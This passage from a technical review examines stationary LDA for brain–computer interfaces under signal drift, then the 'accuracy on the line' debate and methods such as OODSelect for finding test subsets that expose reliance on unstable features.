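Blythe first compared the methods by angular error. The smaller simulation had three sources and three epochs:

- The first source was stable but contained no information about the class.
- The second was stable, with class means 0.7 apart.
- The third had class means 1 apart in the first and last epochs. In the middle epoch, each class mean was drawn at random from a range whose width Blythe varied.

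The correct direction was the second source. With α = 0.1, sLDA came within 10° to 20° of it, while LDA often chose a wrong direction. Without any drift, LDA would weight the third and second sources in the ratio 1 to 0.7, giving a direction 55° from the correct one. Blythe attributes sLDA's remaining error to data sets in which the changes in the third source happened to be too small to outweigh its better separation of the classes.

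The larger simulation, introduced earlier, had six sources and seven epochs, with 100 random data sets for each combination of α and κ. The class means differed by 2 in the drifting source and by 1.2 in the only strongly informative stable source, which served as the reference direction. At low α, sLDA had smaller angles to this direction than LDA. When the training data drifted only a little, sLDA needed a small α to find the right direction, but with more drift, larger values also worked. The table above shows the same pattern.

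LDA's angle also improved as the training data drifted more, although LDA ignores epochs. As in the two-feature example, drift raises the variance of the unstable source in the pooled data, so LDA gives that source less weight. In the larger simulation, with many epochs, LDA's angle would be 59.5° at κ = 0, 41.9° at κ = 1 and 25.2° at κ = 2. It can't fall below 18.4°, because LDA also uses the four weak stable sources. In the smaller simulation, a wider range lets the classes move further apart in the middle epoch, which increases the gap on the drifting source. But the variance grows with the square of the movement, so it eventually outweighs the gap.

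Angular error doesn't depend on a test shift, but in these experiments it depends on how much the tester makes the training data drift. sLDA has a large advantage over LDA under moderate drift. Under heavy drift, LDA already avoids the unstable source, so sLDA improves on it less.

### Accuracy when the last epoch drifts further

A smaller angle doesn't guarantee better accuracy, so Blythe also tested classification. Blythe trained the methods on seven epochs, each with 11 examples per class, with κ = 0.5, and tested them on an eighth epoch with 150 examples per class. The test epoch's offset varied from 0.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. For sLDA, α was 0.1.

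The first version kept the six sources described above, with only one strongly informative stable source. sLDA did not beat LDA, even though this α had given small angles. The second version had two stable sources with gaps of 2, a drifting source with a gap of only 1, and three sources with no class information. In this version, sLDA could beat LDA. Blythe concludes that sLDA can improve on LDA only if the stable directions separate the classes considerably better than the drifting one.

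The accuracy formula doesn't support so general a conclusion. With unlimited data in each epoch, it gives these predictions for LDA and the corrected sLDA:

| Simulation | sLDA overtakes LDA at an offset of | LDA at offset 3 | sLDA at offset 3 | Blythe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong stable source | about 1.5 | 56% | 75% | sLDA no better |
| Two strong stable sources | about 1.2 | 87% | 92% | sLDA can be better |

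The predicted gain is much larger in the first simulation, the one where sLDA failed. Both predicted crossings lie well within the range of offsets Blythe tested.

The small training set may explain part of the discrepancy. With 11 examples per class, epochs differ by chance even along a perfectly stable direction. At α = 0.1, the weighted penalty on such a direction has a standard deviation of about 0.3, while the whole separation term in the first simulation can't be much above 0.15. sLDA may therefore have chosen directions that looked stable by chance. In the second simulation, the separation term for the best stable direction is about twice as large as in the first, so chance would matter somewhat less.

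This doesn't fit easily with the small angles that Blythe found at the same α. However, the description of the angle simulation gives both 50 and 11 as the number of examples per class in each epoch. If the number was 50, the chance variation would be only about 0.06.

Poor optimisation is another possibility. Blythe found the best direction for sLDA by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a starting direction to increase the objective. As a check, Blythe also fitted LDA by gradient ascent instead of using its exact formula. This version, gradLDA, did even worse than LDA in the transfer simulations. The LDA ratio has only one peak, apart from the same direction reversed, so gradient ascent should reach the exact solution if it runs long enough. Blythe suggests that a better optimiser might also improve sLDA.

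The simulation may also have differed from its description. One passage says two independent random numbers were added to the class means in each epoch, but the equations give both classes the same offset. With independent offsets, the gap between the classes would change too, and the predictions above would not apply. The training procedure also sets the threshold using the sum of the class means instead of half the sum. Any of these problems could have contributed, but the published results don't show which did.

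### Eighty recordings

The real data, described by Samek, Blythe and colleagues in *Robust Spatial Filtering with Beta Divergence*, came from 80 healthy volunteers who had never used a brain–computer interface. The calibration session had 75 trials of each of three imagined movements. Later the same day, each person used the two movements easiest to tell apart to control a cursor in 300 feedback trials.

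Blythe trained on the calibration session, with 75 trials per class, and tested on the feedback session, with 150 per class. Blythe first applied common spatial patterns (CSP), a standard method that finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signals vary strongly during one imagined movement and weakly during the other. This reduced each trial to six numbers, the variances of the signal in six such combinations. For sLDA, Blythe divided the training trials into seven epochs, and either fixed α or chose it by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.

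Several other methods used the same recordings:

- Regularised LDA corrects the covariance estimates for small samples.
- gradLDA uses sLDA's optimiser without the penalty.
- randLDA replaces the penalty with a random function of the direction.
- SSA removes drifting combinations of electrodes before CSP and LDA.

sLDA made fewer errors than LDA. Blythe, Samek and Müller (2011), in *Stationary Linear Discriminant Analysis*, a conference abstract on the same work, give mean error rates of 29.5% for LDA and 27.7% for sLDA. The difference is about five of the 300 test trials. The median error fell from 31.0% to 26.5%. These figures probably belong to the version with α fixed at 0.5, because the abstract's p-value matches the thesis's result for that version before correction for multiple tests. The gains were largest for people whose error rate under LDA was high.

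The next table gives one-sided p-values from the thesis, corrected for nine comparisons. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two methods across the 80 people, so a few extreme results have limited influence. The t-test compares the mean difference with its variability.

| Comparison | Wilcoxon test | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| sLDA, cross-validated α, against LDA | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
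| sLDA, α = 0.5, against LDA | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| gradLDA against LDA | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Regularised LDA against LDA | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0045 |
| randLDA, α = 0.6, against LDA | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.068 |
| SSA against LDA | 1 | 1 |
| sLDA, cross-validated α, against regularised LDA | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| sLDA, cross-validated α, against gradLDA | 1 | 1 |

The gradLDA method, which has no drift penalty, also beat LDA convincingly, so Blythe's first comparison is weaker evidence for penalising drift than it would seem alone. Even randLDA beat LDA on the Wilcoxon test, and it had the highest median accuracy of the methods Blythe plotted. Its improvement was not significant on the t-test because it did badly for a few people, which lowered its mean.

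### What the controls show

The p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ is good evidence that sLDA made fewer errors than LDA on these recordings, but it doesn't show why. sLDA differs from LDA in both its penalty and its optimiser. gradLDA has the same optimiser as sLDA but no penalty, so comparing the two tests the penalty. The uncorrected p-values for that comparison, with a fixed α, were 0.45 on the Wilcoxon test and 0.26 on the t-test. The penalty may still have had a small benefit that 80 people were too few to reveal, but most of the improvement over LDA could have come from something else.

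Blythe considers whether gradLDA acted as regularisation, meaning that stopping the optimiser early kept it from fitting accidents of a small training set. Four simulations without drift compared gradLDA with exact LDA:

- When all six sources were equally informative, LDA was better.
- Adding extreme outliers gave gradLDA no advantage.
- When one source was informative and the other five were weak, gradLDA could be better by up to one percentage point.
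- The advantage shrank as a second and a third source became more informative.

Blythe argues that regularisation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because many people's gains on the recordings were well above one point. Blythe also argues that regularised LDA should have been hard to beat if the data were Gaussian. This second argument is weak if Blythe used the variances as described, since variances are never negative and often skewed. In their later study of the same recordings, Samek and colleagues took the logarithm of each variance, a common way to reduce the skew.

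The random control isn't quite neutral either. It adds wᵀRw to the objective, where each entry of the matrix R is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaged over many such matrices, this term equals half the square of the sum of the six weights, so it favours weights that all have the same sign. A matrix whose entries were equally likely to be positive or negative would have been a better control.

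Another control would shuffle each class's training trials among the epochs before fitting sLDA. The optimiser, penalty and number of trials would stay the same, but the epochs would no longer follow the order of the recording. If sLDA worked equally well, its gains could not come from avoiding change over time. Elsewhere in the thesis, Blythe shuffles a recording in time to get a roughly stationary baseline, and uses it to judge whether the components that SSA picks out as stationary still change more than chance would explain.

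Individual gains from sLDA need careful interpretation. Person 74 gained the most, but the underlying problem was an outlier, not gradual drift. Samek and colleagues apparently examine the same person in their later study, where they trace the failure of ordinary CSP to a strong artifact at a single electrode in one calibration trial. A version of CSP designed for outliers, which gives less weight to such trials, cut this person's error rate from 48.6% to 11.0%. sLDA's penalty may have helped because one extreme trial makes its epoch look very different from the others.

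### Drift during training and drift afterwards

The penalty can help on new data only if the directions that change during training also change between training and test. Blythe tested whether they do using group-wise SSA, which treats each class separately so that differences between the classes aren't counted as change over time. For each person, one analysis found the direction of greatest change among the seven training epochs, and a second found the direction of greatest change between the training and test sessions.

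The two directions had little relation to each other, so most of the changes sLDA avoided were not the ones that mattered later. This result is stronger evidence against the intended explanation than the accuracy comparison alone, because it tests the step that must work for the penalty to help.

However, LDA's direction was often close to the direction of greatest change between training and test. The angles between the two differed from those between random directions in six dimensions, with p far below 0.0001. Blythe suggests that almost any departure from LDA's direction might therefore have improved stability, whether it came from a drift penalty, a random term or an imperfect optimiser.

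This could explain why such different methods all helped, but the departure from LDA's direction would have to be fairly large. If that direction coincided exactly with a displacement of both classes, its exposure to the displacement would be at a maximum, and a small turn would make little difference. Turning it by 10° would reduce the exposure by only 1.5%, and turning it by 30° would reduce it by 13%. If the directions were only partly aligned, a small turn could matter more, but a random one would be about as likely to increase the exposure as to reduce it.

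Blythe also suggests why the most informative direction in training might be the one that changes most. During calibration, people see a cue showing which movement to imagine. Activity in visual areas may then reveal the class, but this activity is absent when they control the cursor. Samek, Kawanabe and Müller describe a similar problem in *Divergence-based Framework for Common Spatial Patterns Algorithms*. If the cue is an arrow, people may make tiny eye movements towards it, and CSP may learn to detect those instead of the imagined movement. Because the cue is present throughout calibration, the signal can look stable in every training epoch.

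A different kind of change may dominate within the training session. In *Explorative Data Analysis for Changes in Neural Activity*, Blythe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) developed a method to separate changes that affect every imagined movement from those that affect only one. Each of their epochs contains the same number of trials of each movement, so changes specific to one movement partly average out and SSA mainly finds the shared ones. In one person's recording, the strongest shared change looked like muscle activity. They note that changes in brain activity are typically weaker than those caused by artifacts. A penalty based on calibration data may therefore mostly reduce a classifier's reliance on muscle artifacts, even if the later problem is the missing cue.

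The mismatch also limits cross-validation. Every fold comes from the calibration session, so cross-validation selects the α that works best on calibration data, which is not necessarily the one that will work best once the person starts controlling the cursor.

### Later stationary methods

Other researchers applied the same idea one step earlier, when combining the electrode signals. *Stationary common spatial patterns for brain-computer interfacing* (2012) describes the best-known of these methods, *stationary CSP*, which penalises combinations whose strength varies between trials of the same movement. Like sLDA, it learns about change only from the training data.

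Samek, Meinecke and Müller (2012), in *Transferring Subspaces Between Subjects in Brain-Computer Interfacing*, point out that such methods can't capture changes that first appear between training and test. They therefore learned about those changes from other users. For each of these users, they compared the covariance matrices of the training and test sessions and found the directions that changed most. They then combined these directions across users, kept the most common ones and prevented CSP from using them for the new user. Cross-validation on the new user's training data couldn't capture those changes either, so they chose the method's settings that worked best on the other users' test sessions.

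The experiments used data from ten people in two data sets. In the first, the cues were visual during training and spoken during the test, and in the second, the type of visual cue changed. Mean accuracy rose from 76.9% with ordinary CSP to 78.9% (p = 0.045). In the first data set, the main directions of change were similar across users and involved areas at the back and sides of the head that process sight and sound, as expected when a visual cue becomes a spoken one.

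The benefit was less consistent when the sessions took place on different days. For five other people, mean accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.9%, but one person accounted for most of the increase and two people's accuracy fell slightly. The directions of change were also less similar between users. Borrowing these directions from other users seems to work better when everyone goes through the same change in the experiment than when each person's signals change for different reasons.

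Samek and colleagues also found that the directions of greatest change overlapped less with the directions chosen by CSP than random directions would. This may be compatible with Blythe's finding that the most informative direction was often the one that changed most, because Samek and colleagues compared directions among all the electrodes, while Blythe looked only at the six features that remained after CSP. CSP may remove most of the change but leave some in the features that LDA relies on most. The experiments also used different people and different changes between training and test.

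The evidence for removing unstable components before classification is mixed. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (2019) cites earlier work in which using only stationary components improved the classification of imagined movements. In Blythe's 80 recordings, stationary subspace analysis (SSA) helped some people but did not significantly improve classification overall. SSA does not identify which changes harm classification, so it can discard useful information along with the drift.

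Stationary methods are now one approach among many. In the 2025 review by Cecotti and colleagues, about a quarter of the classified papers concern spatial filtering and feature extraction, the group that includes stationary CSP and SSA, and about 40% concern classifiers that adapt during use. *A confidence-gated source selection strategy for cross-session transfer in brain–computer interfaces* describes instability between sessions as a major unresolved problem and reports that most methods for it align the training and test distributions before classification. Alignment requires some data from the new session, but it can respond to changes that never occurred in training. These methods are still difficult to compare because, as Cecotti and colleagues note, the field has no standard protocol for evaluating them under non-stationarity.

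## When a shifted test set can reveal reliance on unstable features

Methods such as sLDA are based on the assumption that an ordinary classifier relies on unstable features and loses accuracy when they change. On many shifted test sets for image classifiers, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy also had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This once seemed to show that reliance on unstable features rarely matters, but researchers have since argued that most of those test sets could not have exposed the problem.

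### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set (out-of-distribution accuracy) against its accuracy on a held-out test set from its training distribution (in-distribution accuracy). For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

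The lines are straightest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point can halve the number of errors.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight line accounts for on this scale. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labeled photographs.

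| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
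| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models could lose a lot of accuracy under these shifts, but the loss was predictable where models fell close to the line. In several of the data sets, changing a model's size, settings, length of training or amount of training data moved the model along the line.

There were exceptions even in this study. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumors in tissue images, and the test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on those images. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44.

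### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple Gaussian model as a possible explanation. The two classes are equally common, with means μ and −μ, and within each class the features are independent with variance σ². A linear classifier with unit weight vector w and threshold zero has accuracy Φ(wᵀμ/σ), which is wᵀμ/σ on the probit scale.

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is

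(α/γ)(wᵀμ/σ) + (β/(γσ)) wᵀΔ.

The first term is the in-distribution accuracy, on the probit scale, multiplied by α/γ. If β is zero, the class means keep their direction and the second term disappears, so all linear classifiers lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% in-distribution accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

If β isn't zero, the second term moves classifiers off the line, but only slightly when there are many features, since Δ is then almost at right angles to w. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

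(β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

where d is the number of features. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, the limit at 95% probability is 0.004 for 100,000 features. For two features it is 0.96, nearly the whole distance between an accuracy of 50% and one of 84%.

The features don't have to be independent, but the shape of their covariance, Σ, has to stay the same. The line still holds if the shift multiplies Σ by a constant, but not if it adds equal noise in every direction to data that vary more in some directions than others. This could explain the poor fit for noisy photographs. To check, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

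The theorem assumes that Δ is independent of the classifiers. This fails if the shift runs along a feature that the classifiers have learned to use, because wᵀΔ is then no longer small. Miller and colleagues note that someone who knows the models can choose Δ so that the relation between the two accuracies is far from linear. They also assume that α is positive, which rules out a swap of the two classes. Their model therefore shows how a linear relation can arise when the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, but it does not cover the shifts that sLDA was designed for.

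### From the line to a conclusion about unstable features

If models gained in-distribution accuracy by exploiting unstable features, the gains should disappear or turn into losses on shifted data. On most benchmarks, the gains carried over. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had also found that ordinary training, done carefully, was as accurate as specialised methods across the DomainBed data sets. Some researchers concluded that harmful unstable features are rare in practice, and that the best way to improve robustness is to improve in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it was unclear whether this was the only or the best way.

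High accuracy on a shifted test set doesn't show that a model avoids an unstable feature if that feature still correlates with the label in the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model was trained to recognise a collapsed lung from X-rays, but many of the patients with this condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. If most patients with a collapsed lung at a second hospital have also been treated, a model that relies on the tube will do well there too. It may still miss the condition in untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

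### A condition for a suitable test split

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) give a condition that a split between training and test data must meet to reveal harmful reliance on unstable features. The best predictor for the training distribution that uses all the features must be less accurate on the test data than the best one that uses only the stable features. They call a benchmark that fails this condition misspecified for this purpose.

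A shifted test set satisfies this condition only if the unstable correlation reverses or becomes weak enough. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes this weakening as a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio.

The two-feature example shows how much weakening is enough. There, A is the best predictor that uses both features, and C is the best that uses only the stable one. Suppose that the gap between the class means on the unstable feature changes at test time and everything else stays the same. A is then less accurate than C if the gap is below

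b(√(τ² + b²) − b)/τ,

where τ = 2 and b = 1.2 are the training gaps on the two features. This comes to 0.68, so the gap has to shrink by about two-thirds but doesn't have to reverse. If the gap stays at 2, the standard deviation of the unstable feature has to rise from 1 to about 2.2. A common offset also satisfies the condition if it exceeds the crossing point of about 1.48 found earlier.

The last column shows what happens to the line for many classifiers whose directions are evenly spaced between C's and A's. It gives the correlation between their in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies on the probit scale.

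| Test gap on unstable feature | A | C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 87.8% | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 77.0% | 72.6% | 0.92 |
| 0.68 | 72.6% | 72.6% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 72.6% | −0.48 |
| 0 | 62.1% | 72.6% | −0.89 |
| −2 (classes swapped) | 29.2% | 72.6% | −0.97 |

The correlation is already weak by the time A and C are equally accurate, and it soon becomes negative. This matches the theoretical result of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds.

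The condition is strict, because a benchmark can fail it and still give a higher score to a classifier that relies less on an unstable feature. In the row for a gap of 1, A still beats C, so the split counts as misspecified. But B, which gives the unstable feature half as much weight as A does, beats them both with an accuracy of 78.3%.

The absence of a line doesn't show that a split is suitable either. Random noise disrupted the line for CIFAR-10 without reversing any correlation between a feature and the label. A shift can also be so severe that every model fails and no trend is visible. An evaluator who picks benchmarks only because they lack a line may include some that measure something other than reliance on unstable features.

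Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited well-known data sets and found that most of them still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the data sets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a set of benchmarks based on real applications. The team also lists a few suitable data sets and suggests looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the usual correlations without any action by the tester. It recommends against averaging results across data sets, because the average can hide the results of a few informative benchmarks among many where using every correlation in the training data improves accuracy.

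### OODSelect

A test set that fails the condition as a whole may still contain examples on which unstable features lower accuracy. Suppose 70% of a set of wildlife photographs were taken in daylight and the rest in infrared. If a better model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on the daylight photographs but lowers it from 50% to 40% on the infrared ones, overall accuracy still rises from 57% to 68%.

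Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples without knowing in advance what they have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the same data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the training settings.
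2. Make a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per out-of-distribution example. An entry is 1 if the model classifies the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for S columns on which the models' average accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.
4. Compute the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

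There are far too many subsets to try them all in step 3. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search may not find the best subset, so it can miss negative correlations stronger than those it finds.

The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The models learned from four data sources to tell whether an X-ray had a medical finding, and the out-of-distribution set was 71,433 images from a fifth source. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over all these images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

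Terra Incognita is a collection of wildlife photographs. Models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on photographs from a fourth. The correlation between the models' accuracy at the training locations and their accuracy at the fourth was 0.89 on the full test set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. Bobcats in the subset were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest of the test set included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

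The next table gives the largest subset the researchers found for each task with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor detection, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from several photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
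| Tumor detection, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in different artistic styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In PACS, where the models were tested on sketches, the correlation is 0.81 for the full set and close to zero for a subset containing 60% of the examples. Such subsets aren't guaranteed to exist, because if every example became easier as models improved, no selection would produce a reliable negative correlation.

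Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared OODSelect with two simpler ways to choose examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so using a smaller test set doesn't by itself remove the correlation. The examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect wasn't just selecting difficult examples. The results were similar with rank correlations, which limit the influence of unusual models. When the researchers selected X-rays using some families of architectures and tested the selection on others, the negative correlation varied in strength but remained.

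### Are the selected examples representative?

An optimiser that searches a large test set for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the result could be an accident of the search. Testing separate models on the selected images partly addresses this worry. If better models had done worse on those images only by chance, new models would not repeat the pattern. But the new models are tested on the same images, so the test doesn't show that photographs from another camera or X-rays from another hospital would contain a similar group, or that it would make up a similar share of the images.

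The size of a subset is also weak evidence of how many of its examples cause the negative correlation. For example, better models might do worse on 5,000 images, while all models are equally accurate on another 50,000. Combining the two sets makes the decline in average accuracy 11 times smaller than on the 5,000 alone, but the correlation before the probit transformation stays the same, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Better models may therefore do worse on only a small fraction of the 55,000 X-rays.

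For the same reason, a correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. The correlation on the full set is still 0.86, so gains on the remaining 16,433 X-rays must more than offset the losses on the selected ones. Ignoring the probit scale, accuracy on the remaining X-rays must rise with in-distribution accuracy more than 3.3 times as steeply as it falls on the selected ones. A developer would want to know how much accuracy is lost for each group of patients before rejecting a model that is better overall.

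Label errors could also explain why some of the images were selected. If a healthy patient's X-ray is mislabeled, a model that correctly recognises it as healthy is marked wrong, and this will happen more often to better models. The near-zero correlation for the most misclassified examples is some evidence against this explanation, since many mislabeled images should be among them. Experts could test it more directly by checking a sample of the selected images.

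Medical records give some idea of what the selected X-rays have in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But images in the category for less common pleural conditions made up 68% of the selected subset, only modestly more than their 61% share of the full set. For natural photographs, the researchers used language models to look for descriptions that fit the selected images better than the rest. This produced candidates such as frost and motion blur, but the results were inconsistent.

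The subsets also depend on the models' training data. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, classified the same images without training on these tasks. Their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the in-distribution data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence of robustness, because both sets may be new to these models or both may have been in their training data. The result does show that the selected images are hard in a particular way for models that learned from a particular training set, and so aren't a general-purpose robustness test.

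Researchers also disagree about whether a correlation is "spurious" if it improves accuracy on the whole out-of-distribution set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a harmful association, such as one between occupation and gender, may be so common that it appears in both the training and test data. Its average effect on accuracy can then be positive even though it harms the people who don't fit it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that researchers call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalise in the specific way they want. Whether average accuracy or accuracy on a subset matters more depends on how the classifier is used, so it can't be determined from correlations alone.

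### The choice of models

Whether a line appears also depends on which models are plotted. Teney, Oh and colleagues showed this with the Camelyon17 tumor images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks from ten random starting points and measured accuracy after each of ten passes through the training data. In nearly every network, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy on images from the new hospital. The trend was much clearer in a second group of models, which they trained to rely on different features from one another.

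When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the models from the first group with ten passes, the trend disappeared. The models had similar in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy, so the dots formed a vertical line, as in an earlier large study that had reported no trade-off. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds. In these cases, a developer who always picks the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy would miss the models with better out-of-distribution accuracy.

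The two-feature example can produce the opposite mistake, because a plot that includes many poor models can hide a trade-off among the good ones. With a test gap of 0, the correlation across the classifiers between C and A is −0.89. Suppose these classifiers also differ in general quality because each gives some weight to pure-noise features. This multiplies a classifier's accuracy on the probit scale by a factor q, which is the same on both distributions. If q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the correlation becomes +0.79. This is weaker than in most of the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found, but it is strongly positive, even though the test set still satisfies the condition and A still loses to C by more than ten percentage points.

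One remedy is to remove the effect of general model quality before comparing scores. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this for language models by predicting each out-of-distribution score from in-distribution performance, then measuring how the differences between actual and predicted scores on one shifted test set correlate with those on another. Without this step, according to the paper, the correlation would mostly reflect that better models do better on both test sets.

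Noise in the training labels can also make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. Without label noise, the two accuracies were positively correlated. With heavy label noise, the correlation was negative among the networks that had memorised every training label, and weakly positive among the others. In this experiment, the unstable link between region and label therefore made the accuracies negatively correlated only when the networks also memorised wrong labels.

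Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear model. To memorise a wrong label, a classifier has to use nuisance features, which carry no information about the class. Each may get only a small weight, but a shift that pushes against many of them at once can change a decision. For example, suppose a classifier gives each of 30 nuisance features a weight of 0.1, and an input clears the decision threshold by at most 2. The shift moves each feature against its weight by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. By their theorem, at least 81% of such shifts change the decision. When some labels were wrong in their simulations, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy but reduced out-of-distribution accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

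### A built-in win for stable features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues accept a test split only if the best stable predictor beats the best predictor that uses all the features. A more basic objection to this condition is that anyone who tests only on such splits is bound to find that relying on stable features works better. This is Blythe's problem again, because the tester chooses shifts that favor one kind of predictor.

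*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a color that agrees with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data, and a shape that has the same relation to the label in both. A predictor that uses only shape is about 85% accurate on both sets. At p = 0.98, an ordinary predictor is almost 99% accurate in training and 14% accurate on the test. The drop is this large because the test exactly reverses the relation between color and label. If color still agreed with the label in 90% of test examples, a predictor that used only color would be 90% accurate and would beat the one that used only shape.

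The built-in win is less of a problem if the test is meant as a diagnosis. A split with reversed colors is a good way to find out whether a model relies on color, as are X-rays without chest tubes for a model that may rely on the tube. The condition also guarantees a win only for the best possible stable predictor. A real training method has to find the stable features first, and it may fail. In the colored-digit experiment of Wang and colleagues, a method designed to find them was less accurate than ordinary training when there were few training domains. Suitable splits can therefore separate methods that find stable features from methods that are designed to but don't.

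The result of a shifted test also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) discusses the original colored-digit task, in which only one of the three domains reverses the relation between color and label. Adding another domain with a mostly reversed relation brought worst-case accuracy much closer to the median. The reversed test was hard mainly because the other domains contained no reversal.

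### When in-distribution accuracy is the better guide

Many natural shifts leave most correlations in place. New photographs of the same kinds of objects and satellite images from a few years later are realistic tests, and Miller and colleagues found a strong positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for both. If a developer expects changes of this kind, these benchmarks aren't misspecified for the developer's purpose. The developer can then sensibly choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, which requires no labeled data from the new distribution.

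*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, gives a related reason to check in-distribution accuracy first. In one family of models, larger versions were more accurate on shifted images, but after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.358. The larger models did better because they were better classifiers in general, and there was no sign that size made them more robust.

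Avoiding unstable features can also reduce accuracy on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models on questions that models tend to get wrong because of misleading correlations. As the share of these questions in the training set grew, both models became more accurate on questions with new kinds of misleading correlation, but less accurate on questions without any.

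How much accuracy to give up depends on how often the correlation will fail. In the two-feature example, suppose the unstable feature works as in training in some deployments and carries no information in the others, so that its test gap there is 0. A has a higher average accuracy than C unless the feature fails in more than 59% of deployments. If the classes swap places when the feature fails, that threshold falls to 26%. A test on a reversed split can show how badly A would do after a swap, but estimating how often swaps occur requires data from actual deployments.

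## How rankings change with the kind, strength and order of test shifts

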